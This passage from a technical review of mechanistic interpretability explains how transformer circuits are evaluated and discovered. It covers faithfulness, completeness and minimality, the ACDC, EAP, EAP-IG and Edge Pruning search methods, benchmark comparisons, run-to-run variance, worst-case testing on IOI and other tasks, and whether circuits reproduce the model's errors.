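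The effects of resampling and the number of ABC prompts are probably related. Averaging over one prompt is the same as resampling, so adding prompts moves the method from resampling towards a true average. Miller and colleagues suggest that an average over few prompts still contains enough information about particular names to push the model towards wrong answers. They reproduced the 87% score with about four prompts, so a more precise average would have given a higher score. The drop under resampling was statistically significant when they replaced heads ($p = 10^{-5}$) but not when they replaced edges.

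The same choice of method can raise one circuit's score and lower another's. Miller and colleagues found that restricting the IOI circuit to its specified token positions raised its score, while doing the same to the Python documentation circuit lowered its score sharply. This drop suggests that important computation happens at positions the circuit leaves out. For that circuit, replacing edges with averages also gave much better results than replacing them with resampled values.

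Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit as researchers describe it, so a circuit defined as a set of edges should be tested by replacing edges, and one that specifies token positions should be tested at those positions. They do not think there is a single correct answer for other choices, such as whether to use average or resampled values, and the compiled X-Proportion model is an example. A score such as 87% therefore means little without a description of how it was measured. The score is also an average, which hides large differences between prompts.

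### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

The problem with heads and edges in the IOI circuit is an example of a more general one. Makou and colleagues distinguish between two ways to evaluate a circuit that consists of edges. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges clean. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that sends at least one selected edge. If $C$ is the set of selected edges, the components that stay clean are

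$$V_C = \{u : (u,v)\in C \text{ for some } v\}.$$

Source-level evaluation is the same as replacing every component outside $V_C$ as a whole.

In the toy network, suppose the proposed circuit consists of three of the six edges: input to A, A to B, and B to the output. In edge-level evaluation, A reads 2 and adds 2. B receives this 2 from A but a corrupted 0 from the input, so it adds 1. Only B's contribution reaches the output, so the output is 1, or 14% of the model's 7. Source-level evaluation gives the same circuit a score of 100%, because the input, A and B each have a selected outgoing edge, so all their outgoing edges are kept and the whole network is restored.

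To measure this difference in trained models, Makou and colleagues used a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, after which the model should output the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five words with different random ones. The researchers built prompts from words in four frequency bands, plus a control set in which common words appeared more often. They then ran Conmy and colleagues' search method, ACDC, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Three searches for each model and set of words produced 75 circuits, which they tested on held-out prompts.

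The edges that ACDC selected for all five sets of words form a shared core. In edge-level evaluation, the core's accuracy ranged from 12% to 62% across the models. In source-level evaluation, it ranged from 51% to 99%. The increase was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

The 85-point increase is for this core and not for a complete circuit. In the largest model, the core contained on average only 27% of a circuit's edges, and it performed poorly alone. The complete circuits already averaged 88% at edge level, so source-level evaluation could have added at most 12 points. The result still shows that source-level evaluation can make a clearly incomplete set of edges look almost perfect, provided that the set includes an edge from most of the right components. (Makou and colleagues use it to argue that different circuits can reflect the same mechanism.)

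With logit differences, the extra edges can lower the score instead of raising it, as they did for IOI. In both cases, they made the circuit look closer to the model than its selected edges alone would have.

### Completeness

A circuit can reproduce the model's output and still omit parts that the model uses. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, and its logit difference is 4 if at least one route works and 0 if neither does. A circuit with only the first route also gives a difference of 4, so it is perfectly faithful. But if that route fails, the circuit's difference drops to 0, while the model's stays at 4 because the second route still works.

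Wang and colleagues therefore also require completeness. With $F$ as the average logit difference, a circuit $C$ is complete if

$$\big|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)\big|$$

is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. In other words, removing the same components from the circuit and from the model should have similar results. If $K$ is empty, this is just the faithfulness gap. In the example with two routes, removing the first route gives a gap of 4.

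Checking every subset is impractical because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, such as all the name movers, and found only small gaps. They then searched for subsets with large gaps by adding heads to $K$ one at a time, each time choosing the head that increased the gap most. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original difference. The IOI circuit is therefore not complete by the strict definition, although these subsets mixed heads from several groups and had no clear interpretation.

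Wang and colleagues illustrated why the criterion is useful with a smaller circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers and had fewer of the other heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it would be judged better on faithfulness alone. But when they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads, the model did much better than the small circuit, which lacked the heads that take over. The targeted search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

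*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* objects more broadly that these criteria usually sound reasonable in words, but their exact formulas can give counter-intuitive results. For example, the formulas compare averages, so opposite errors can cancel. If the model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0 and the circuit's are 0 and 4, both average 2, so the faithfulness gap is zero even though the circuit is wrong on both prompts.

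### Minimality and circuit size

Adding every component to the circuit would make it both faithful and complete. Wang and colleagues therefore also require minimality, which means that each component must make a difference in at least some situation. For each component $v$, there must be a set $K$ of other circuit components for which

$$\big|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)\big|$$

is large. The set $K$ allows for redundancy. In the model with two routes, removing the first route from a circuit that contains both changes nothing. If the researcher removes the second route first, removing the first one lowers the difference from 4 to 0, so both routes belong in the circuit.

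In the IOI circuit, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's original value for some choice of $K$. This test is lenient because the researchers could choose a different $K$ for each head to bring out its effect, and 1% is only about 0.04. Shi and colleagues point out that completeness and minimality both involve a search over possible circuits, which their own tests avoid.

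Makou and colleagues use "minimality" in a simpler sense, to mean the share of the model's edges that the circuit keeps. This number means little without a faithfulness score, since a researcher can nearly always make a circuit smaller by accepting a lower score. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest judging the two together. They consider it more impressive to recover 80% of performance with 1% of the components than 90% with 10%.

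Comparisons of circuit size also depend on the faithfulness score required. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares IOI circuits in a standard model and in one trained adversarially to make it more robust to misleading inputs. Among the circuit sizes tested, both models needed the same number of edges to reach 85% faithfulness. With roughly 64 to 512 edges, the standard model's circuits scored higher. Above 85 to 90%, its scores levelled off and it needed a much larger circuit to approach full faithfulness, while the robust model's scores kept rising steeply.

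Circuit size can also vary when the target stays the same. In *Circuit Condensation*, repeating one IOI experiment on Qwen3-4B changed the smallest faithful circuit from 18 edges to 67 at the same accuracy, although most of the 23 repeated experiments gave the same size as before.

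## Searching for a circuit edge by edge

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, choosing each patching experiment based on the results of the last. A program can automate this search, but it cannot try every possible circuit, because the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small have $2^{32{,}491}$ subsets. Every automatic method therefore uses a shortcut that causes its own errors.

### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) in 2023. The method starts with the full model and works backwards from the output, testing each component's incoming edges in turn. To test an edge, it replaces the edge's contribution with the corrupted one and measures how much the KL divergence from the full model rises. If the rise is below a threshold $\tau$, the edge stays cut for the rest of the search.

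```
kept = all_edges
for v in components:              # from the output back to the input
    for u in senders(v):          # later layers first
        trial = kept - {(u, v)}
        if KL(model, trial) - KL(model, kept) < tau:
            kept = trial
```

Each test takes place in a model that already lacks the edges cut before it. The toy network from earlier sections shows what this can lead to. Its output is a single number, so the distance from the clean output of 7 stands in for KL divergence. With a threshold of 2.5, the search runs as follows:

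| Edge tested | Output without it | Distance from 7, before and after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to output | 4 | 0 → 3 | Keep |
| A to output | 5 | 0 → 2 | Cut |
| Input to output | 3 | 2 → 4 | Cut |
| A to B | 1 | 4 → 6 | Cut |
| Input to B | 0 | 6 → 7 | Cut |
| Input to A | 0 | 7 → 7 | Cut |

Every cut passed the test, but the remaining circuit has only one edge and outputs 0. The threshold limits the damage from each cut but not the total damage. A small change in the threshold can also change the result abruptly. The search keeps all six edges at a threshold of exactly 2, but only one edge just above 2.

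Researchers therefore run ACDC at several thresholds and compare the circuits' size and faithfulness. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Conmy and colleagues found a circuit with nine heads at $\tau = 0.0575$, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. At $\tau = 0.00398$, ACDC kept 443 edges. This larger circuit included the negative name movers, which the smaller one lacked, but it also included several heads not in Wang and colleagues' circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

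In an OR arrangement, ACDC discards whichever of the two inputs it tests first and then has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a tiny transformer they built with such an arrangement.

By default, ACDC tests higher-numbered heads in a layer before lower-numbered ones. For a task about repeated sequences, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits by reversing this order. Head numbers are arbitrary labels, so a circuit that depends on them partly reflects the search procedure.

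### The greater-than result

ACDC became known for its result on the greater-than task. It kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. All 68 belong to the circuit that researchers had earlier found by hand, and they cover all five of its component types.

ACDC recovered only about a quarter of the 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version of the manual circuit. This run, the best-known result, used the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones instead of KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.01585. That measure did poorly when Conmy and colleagues tested how well ACDC separated the manual circuit's edges from all others across many thresholds. On the greater-than task, it scored 0.461, compared with 0.853 for KL divergence, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

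A search for a high logit difference can also overshoot the full model's value by leaving out negative components. Some IOI circuits found this way had logit differences above 15, while the full model's was about 4 on the same prompts.

### What an exact search costs

Each test takes one forward pass over all the prompts, so a full search of GPT-2 small could take 32,491 passes. The search can skip a component's incoming edges once it has cut all the outgoing ones, which is why the last test in the toy network was unnecessary. In *MechRL*, Khadka measured between 3,401 and 19,940 passes for ten behaviours in GPT-2 small.

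Testing edges one at a time is impractical for larger models. CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion parameters, has 3.88 million edges. At ten passes per second, which is optimistic for a model of that size, testing every edge once would take four and a half days.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates the effect of every replacement from the same few passes. Cutting the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes what $v$ reads by $\tilde{a}_u - a_u$, the difference between the sender's corrupted and clean outputs. If the metric $m$ responds to this change roughly in a straight line, then

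$$\Delta m \;\approx\; (\tilde{a}_u - a_u)^\top \,\frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}\bigg|_{\text{clean}} .$$

The difference in outputs comes from one clean and one corrupted forward pass. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, supplies the gradient for every receiver. After that, scoring each edge takes only a dot product. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so scoring all the edges in GPT-2 small takes the equivalent of four forward passes instead of 32,491. Researchers call this version edge attribution patching, or EAP.

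In the toy network, A's input affects the output both directly and through B, so the gradient there is 2. Cutting the edge from the input to A changes A's input by −2, which gives an estimated effect of −4. This matches the actual drop in the output from 7 to 3. The estimates for the other five edges are also exact, because B's total stays above 1 after any single cut and the network is linear in that range.

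The estimate fails when the response isn't linear. In the corrupted run, B's input is 0 and B adds nothing, and this would still be true if the input were slightly larger. The gradient is therefore zero, and so is the estimated effect of restoring the edge from A to B. But restoring the edge gives B a total input of 2, which raises the output to 1.

Nanda found that the approximation works reasonably well for small changes, such as replacing one head's output, and badly for large ones, such as replacing the whole residual stream. It also fails completely if the metric is KL divergence from the clean run. At the clean input, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every edge gets a score of zero.

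### Averaging gradients along a path

To avoid these flat spots, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined EAP with integrated gradients, an older method for measuring how much each part of an input matters. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the clean embeddings $z$ with the corrupted embeddings $\tilde{z}$ in several proportions and averages the gradients:

$$\text{score}(u,v) = (\tilde{a}_u - a_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L\big(\tilde{z} + \tfrac{k}{n}(z-\tilde{z})\big)}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}.$$

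$L$ is the loss, such as the negative of the logit difference, and Hanna and colleagues use $n = 5$ steps. KL divergence also works here, because the blended inputs give outputs that differ from the clean ones.

In the toy network, the five blended inputs are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. B reads twice each value, so its gradient is 0 at the first step and 1 at the other four, which averages to 0.8. For the edge from A to B, the estimated changes in the output are:

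| Direction | Exact effect | Gradient at the starting point | Average of five gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | −2 | −2 | −1.6 |
| Denoising | +1 | 0 | +1.6 |

The average no longer misses the edge, but it isn't exact for either noising or denoising. It also gives the same magnitude for both, so it cannot show when a component's effects differ between them.

Once the edges are scored, the simplest way to choose a circuit is to keep those with the largest absolute scores, but Hanna and colleagues found that a greedy search over the scored edges gave more faithful circuits. They then removed components left without any incoming or outgoing edges. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, their EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as the EAP circuits, though exact single-edge scores sometimes gave better circuits than either. The EAP circuits overlapped heavily with known circuits even when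 they were less faithful, so high overlap is weak evidence that a search has found a faithful circuit.

### Learning which edges to keep

EAP scores each edge as if all the others were intact, and ACDC never restores an edge it has cut. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead adjusted all the edges together. They gave every edge a mask value $z_{uv}$ between 0 and 1, which mixes the clean and corrupted contributions:

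$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \big( z_{uv}\, a_u + (1 - z_{uv})\, \tilde{a}_u \big).$$

The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent changes the masks. The training objective combines the KL divergence from the full model with a penalty that moves the share of removed edges towards a chosen target. Bhaskar and colleagues also gave each component its own mask, which can switch off all of the component's outgoing edges at once. Without these component masks, it was hard to remove enough edges during training.

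A partly open edge does not correspond to any circuit. If both edges into B in the toy network have a mask value of 0.5, B reads 2 and adds 1. Rounding both masks up makes B add 3, and rounding both down makes it add 0. A network with partly open edges can therefore match the model well even when the rounded circuit doesn't. To reduce this problem, Bhaskar and colleagues draw mask values during training from a distribution that stretches from −0.1 to 1.1, then set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This puts many masks at exactly 0 or 1. After training, they round the rest using a cutoff such as 0.5, and evaluations should use only the resulting circuit.

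On IOI sentences from 30 templates, Edge Pruning needed 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method to reach the same faithfulness. With a single template, it had an advantage only for small circuits. It also perfectly recovered the known circuits of two compiled models. In CodeLlama-13B, it found two circuits for evaluating Boolean expressions, one for prompts with instructions and one for prompts with examples. Each kept about 1,550 edges, less than 0.04% of the total, and matched the full model's performance. However, training uses a lot of memory because it has to store every component's output separately.

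Masks can also overfit, because a search over tens of thousands of adjustable values may find edges that happen to work on the prompts it used. Bhaskar and colleagues note that earlier studies tested circuits on the same examples used to find them. For the 30-template task, they searched on 200 examples, tuned on another 200 and tested on 36,084 more.

### Results on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark by Mueller and colleagues compares search methods at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. At each size $k$, it measures the share $f(C_k)$ of the model's normalised logit difference that the circuit recovers. The benchmark then combines these values into two scores:

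$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk .$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, favours methods that find components with a positive effect. CMD, the circuit-model distance, penalises both shortfalls and overshoots, so 0 is the best score. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to solve IOI with a known circuit. They used it to measure how well each method ranks the true edges above the others. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing should give 0.5.

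Some of their results are below. The last five columns are CMD scores, and a dash means the method needed too much compute to run.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
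| Exact effect of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask (Li and Janson) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs performs best on average, but its lead over plain EAP is small when measured by CMD. Across the eleven combinations of model and task in their table, it averages 0.068 and plain EAP averages 0.075. Most of that gap comes from IOI in Qwen-2.5, and plain EAP did better on both Llama-3.1 tasks shown here.

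More surprisingly, the exact method did worse than a random ranking on the known circuit, although it was the best method for IOI in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave it too few examples because it is so slow. They also point out that even an exact score for one edge may not predict the effect of cutting many edges together.

A method could score well on the benchmark without finding a good small circuit, because both scores are areas over the full range of circuit sizes, and circuits with up to 2% of the edges determine only about 2% of the result. The baselines also don't include ACDC or Edge Pruning. Every evaluation uses paired corrupted prompts, which favours searches that use them too. When EAP used average activations instead of the paired values, its score for IOI in GPT-2 small worsened from 0.03 to 0.29.

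Newer entries mostly refine the attribution methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, describes two approaches as particularly effective: combining several methods, and filtering out components whose contributions are unstable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) keeps the structure of EAP and EAP-IG but replaces the gradient calculation with an attribution rule called RelP, which it tests on the benchmark's tasks for Llama-3.1.

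### A search procedure that transfers between tasks

All these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. In 2026, Khadka used reinforcement learning to train a single network to prune edges for many behaviours. EAP-IG first narrows GPT-2 small to 3,000 candidate edges. At each step, the trained network, or policy, either removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, removes all the remaining edges out of one component, or stops. Its reward increases as the circuit shrinks, with a heavy penalty if faithfulness falls below a target.

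Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours and then compared it with ACDC and EAP-IG on ten, seven of them new to it. The target was a faithfulness of 0.9, on a scale where 1 means no KL divergence from the model and 0 is the result of cutting every edge:

| Behaviour | ACDC: edges (passes) | EAP-IG with greedy selection: edges | Policy: edges (passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
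| Greater-than | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| Python documentation | 502 (19,940) | 2,000 | 725 (2,448) |
| Gendered pronouns | 67 (4,155) | 100 | 390 (2,422) |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 (9,782) | 2,000 | 700 (2,494) |

ACDC found much smaller circuits than the policy in all five cases, though the comparison slightly favors ACDC because the policy's IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 and ACDC's had 0.90. On a task about countries and their capitals, however, ACDC's faithfulness never got above 0.72. EAP-IG did well on greater-than and gendered pronouns but needed thousands of edges for some of the other tasks.

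The policy's low pass count per behaviour is misleading because it leaves out training and adaptation. Training the policy took about 600,000 passes, and adapting it to each new behaviour took roughly 40,000 more, which is more than ACDC used on any of the ten. Khadka doesn't claim that the policy needs fewer passes overall, and presents the result as evidence that a search procedure can transfer between behaviours. ACDC is still the better choice for a researcher who wants one small circuit in GPT-2 small.

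### How much the results vary

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much edge scores and circuits change with the data. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the effect's average size. For EAP scores, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If a score's standard deviation equals its mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. This is accurate enough to identify the strongest edges, but edges close to the cutoff can still move in or out of the circuit.

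To see how this affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues created 100 datasets by drawing examples at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and ran EAP-IG on each. They compared pairs of circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The index averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their edges. It was higher when they generated new datasets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799).

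Changing the method's settings could have a larger effect. For the greater-than task in an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2 1B, one combination of settings gave a circuit with an index of only 0.086 relative to the most typical circuit.

Many of these circuits were tiny and worked badly, which probably exaggerates the instability. The IOI circuits for the same Llama model had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model's answer on at least 69% of prompts. With so few edges, a small change has a large effect on the index. Two six-edge circuits that share four edges, for example, have an index of only 0.5. The results are good evidence that a single EAP-IG run can be unreliable, but they don't show that larger, more faithful circuits vary as much.

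A method that finds more stable circuits does not necessarily find more faithful ones. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* compares EAP-IG with a related method, CEAP, whose circuits overlap at least as much from run to run but are not consistently closer to the model's behaviour. The paper's explanation is that both methods calculate scores along a path from corrupted to clean activations in the intact model, but cutting the excluded edges moves the model off that path.

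### From a shortlist to a confirmed circuit

Nanda recommends using attribution patching to choose which edges to test, then running real patching on the highest-scoring ones. The shortlist should be generous, because later tests only remove edges and cannot restore one that was left out. Khadka needed a shortlist of 3,000 edges, about 9% of the total, to reach a faithfulness of 0.9 on every behaviour except induction, the task of continuing a repeated sequence, which would have needed about 16,000. A researcher should check that the whole shortlist is faithful before starting to prune it.

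An exact search such as ACDC can then test each edge on the shortlist, with every other edge already cut. A shortlist of 3,000 edges takes at most 3,000 passes per threshold. Repeating the search on resampled prompts shows which edges depend on the sample, and Makou and colleagues suggest keeping those that appear in most runs. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that a circuit should have an average Jaccard index of at least 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets to be called stable.

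Combining edges from several runs creates an untested circuit, so the final circuit needs its own test even if every run that contributed to it was faithful. The researcher should cut all the excluded edges together, using exact replacement, on prompts not used in the search or in choosing the threshold. For IOI, these prompts should also contain new names and objects, as the benchmark's private test set does, so that a circuit cannot score well just because it suits the names used to find it.

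## Testing the circuit on individual inputs and against random circuits

A final test on new prompts usually gives a single average, which can look good even if the circuit fails completely on some prompts. Suppose a model is almost certain of the right answer on each of 100 prompts. Circuit A's KL divergence from the model is 0.02 on 95 prompts and 6 on the other five, which averages 0.32. On those five prompts, it gives the right answer a probability of only about 0.25%. Circuit B has a divergence of 0.4 on every prompt, so its average is worse than A's, but it gets every prompt right, giving the right answer a probability of about 67% each time.

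Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, looked for such reversals by comparing pairs of equal-sized circuits under resample ablation. Four search methods had found these circuits for IOI, greater-than and two other tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the circuit with the better average KL divergence was worse at reproducing the model's behaviour on new prompts. Some of these losses may be small. When Geng and colleagues swapped edges in the published IOI circuit to make their own variants, reversals lowered agreement with the model's answers by an average of 2.75 percentage points, measured on only 100 prompts.

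### A million pairs of prompts

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used edge replacement to examine the worst-case performance of published circuits for IOI, greater-than and the docstring task (completing Python documentation). For each task, they drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs and paired every clean input with every corrupted one, which gave a million pairs.

The prompts in these crossed pairs differ more than the ones researchers used to find the circuits. In the original IOI pairs, for example, both sentences have the same place and object, but in crossed pairs these can differ too. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore also tested a million pairs matched in the original way. The KL divergences were:

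| | IOI | Docstring | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed pairs: mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| Crossed pairs: 99th percentile | 9.25 | 8.03 | 4.23 |
| Crossed pairs: maximum | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |
| Original pairing: mean | 0.59 | 1.38 | 0.08 |
| Original pairing: 99th percentile | 2.49 | 4.57 | 0.33 |
| Original pairing: maximum | 8.83 | 9.97 | 0.60 |

With crossed pairs, the IOI circuit does badly even on average, with a mean divergence of 5.15. If the model were certain of its answer, that divergence would mean that the circuit gave the answer a probability of 0.6%. With the original pairing, the mean divergence is 0.59, which corresponds to a probability of 55%. But the worst pair is more than 15 standard deviations above that mean, and about one pair in a thousand has a divergence above 3.85.

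In the worst IOI pair, the clean input is "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" and the corrupted input is "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". The model predicts "Tiffany", but the circuit's top prediction is "them", which would naturally complete the corrupted sentence.

Six of the ten worst crossed pairs for IOI involve a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active when the object is romantic. The ten pairs alone are weak evidence, because four of them use the same clean sentence about a kiss. Across the ten, the correct answer is usually a woman's name and the names in the corrupted sentence are usually men's, so gender could be the cause instead. The full sample gives better support, since kisses and necklaces have especially high divergences in the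 top percentiles, although the circuit also does badly on some other objects. The dataset has only eight objects, so this experiment doesn't test how the circuit handles others.

For the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicts "file" even though that word doesn't appear in the clean input. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso conclude that components outside the circuit play a strong role in this task, perhaps only on certain inputs.

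The greater-than circuit is the most reliable of the three. In its ten worst crossed pairs, its first choice always matches the model's. The highest divergence comes from a clean year of 1694 and a corrupted year of 1601. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out that only five endings are valid after 94, while almost any ending is valid after 01. This probably explains part of the divergence. If the model spread its probability evenly over 95 to 99 and the circuit did the same over 02 to 99, the divergence would be $\ln(98/5) \approx 3.0$, compared with the measured 5.31.

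### Whether crossed pairs are a fair test

Crossing the pairs is a harsher test than the procedure that produced these circuits. A circuit may fail because the two prompts conflict about something researchers never claimed it could explain, such as how the object affects the next word.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the design by pointing to Wang and colleagues' explanation of IOI, in which heads find names, detect repetition and suppress the repeated name, all without depending on the place or object. They add that the model doesn't need the extra information that crossing removes, and that all the inputs still follow the same narrow template.

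This is a reasonable test of the verbal explanation, because an explanation that doesn't mention the object should still hold when the object changes. It is a less fair test of how the circuit chooses between the two names, because a different object can also change the probability of words like "them" or "her", which raises the KL divergence.

The results with the original pairing are therefore stronger evidence against the IOI circuit. In all ten of the bad cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list for this pairing, the circuit's top prediction is the giver's name. Given Stephen and Jacob, with Jacob giving a necklace, the model predicts "Stephen" and the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence. The S-inhibition heads should prevent this mistake, and a difference in place or object cannot be the cause. Eight of the ten sentences involve a kiss, necklace or ring, and the correct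 names are now mixed in gender, which makes the romantic explanation somewhat more plausible. All ten also contain the phrase "had a lot of fun", so the wording may matter too.

### How many prompts are enough

The largest divergence in a sample depends on which prompts it includes, so Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many prompts a researcher needs to put an upper limit on a high percentile of the divergence.

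Suppose a researcher measures the divergence on 59 independent pairs. The largest divergence is below the true 95th percentile only if all 59 pairs fall in the lower 95% of the distribution, which has a probability of $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. The largest divergence is therefore an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. But this bound may be much too high, because it is the most extreme value measured.

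A larger sample allows a tighter bound. Let $x_p$ be the true $p$-th percentile, with $p$ written as a fraction, and let $\epsilon$ be a safety margin. The researcher sorts $n$ values from lowest to highest and takes the one at position $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$ as the bound $\hat{x}_p$. Then

$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n\rceil - 1;\; n, p\big),$$

where $F_{\text{Binom}}$ is the probability of getting at most that many successes in $n$ trials, each with probability $p$. A success here is a value from the lower part of the distribution, and the bound fails only if there are too many of them.

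Putting an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence and a margin of one percentage point requires 1,282 independent samples. The researcher uses the 1,231st lowest value as the bound. On average, about 1,218 of the 1,282 values lie below the true 95th percentile. The bound is too low only if 1,231 or more do, and the chance of that is about 5%. Rarer failures need larger samples. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.05 percentage points requires 31,236.

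Each clean input appears in 1,000 of the million crossed pairs, so the pairs don't count as a million independent samples. One sentence that is hard for the circuit can produce up to 1,000 high values. If the divergence depended only on the clean input, the million pairs would contain 1,000 separate measurements, each repeated 1,000 times. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso treat the crossed pairs as 1,000 independent samples, which they consider an underestimate. This gives 91.9% confidence for the 95th percentile with a margin of one point. They drew the million pairs for the original pairing independently, so the formula applies directly there.

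A percentile bound also applies only to the distribution of prompts that the researcher sampled, and it doesn't limit the maximum. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software that proves mathematical statements about neural networks to get a true worst-case guarantee. They join the full model to a copy of its circuit and check that

$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z},$$

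where $f_G$ is the model, $f_C$ is the circuit with fixed replacement values, $\delta$ is the allowed difference and $\mathcal{Z}$ is a continuous region of inputs, such as all small changes to an image. A second version covers every replacement value that inputs in such a region could produce. Hadad and colleagues tested these methods on image models, not language models.

### Prompts that the model gets wrong

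A circuit should also reproduce the model's mistakes, but rare mistakes barely affect an average over all prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 IOI prompts and found 884 on which GPT-2 small ranks the giver's name above the correct one. A circuit that always chose the correct name would agree with the model on more than 99% of these prompts while reproducing none of its errors.

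Zhang and colleagues measured agreement separately on prompts that the model gets right and wrong:

| IOI circuit | Resampling: model right | Resampling: model wrong | Averages: model right | Averages: model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 26 heads | 91.2% | 40.6% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 91.5% | 24.8% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 97.8% | 51.4% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
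| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 93.7% | 17.6% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

A coin flip between the two names would reproduce half of the model's errors, and all but one of these error scores are below that. The error scores are higher under resampling partly because the circuits make more mistakes in general. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the 26-head circuit gives the wrong name on 40.6% of the prompts that the model gets wrong but on only 8.8% of those the model gets right.

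Models tend to make errors when the two answers are nearly tied, and small differences between the circuit and the model can then change the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing errors with correct answers that were equally close to a tie. The gap remained for every IOI circuit in the table.

They then searched for attention heads that would recover the missing errors. With average activations as replacements, adding 63 combinations of head and token position to the 26-head circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on 26,000 new prompts. Agreement on the prompts the model gets right fell by only 0.4 points. Under resampling, the same additions raised both scores, from 40.9% to 60.9% on errors and from 91.4% to 97.7% on correct answers.

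For the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced, Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads read from the object of the sentence with information from the word "snack". The circuit then chose the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. So the object can affect which name GPT-2 small chooses, at least on some prompts where the model fails. This supports uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion that the published circuit leaves out an effect of the object, though it doesn't show that romantic objects have a special effect.

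### Three strict hypothesis tests

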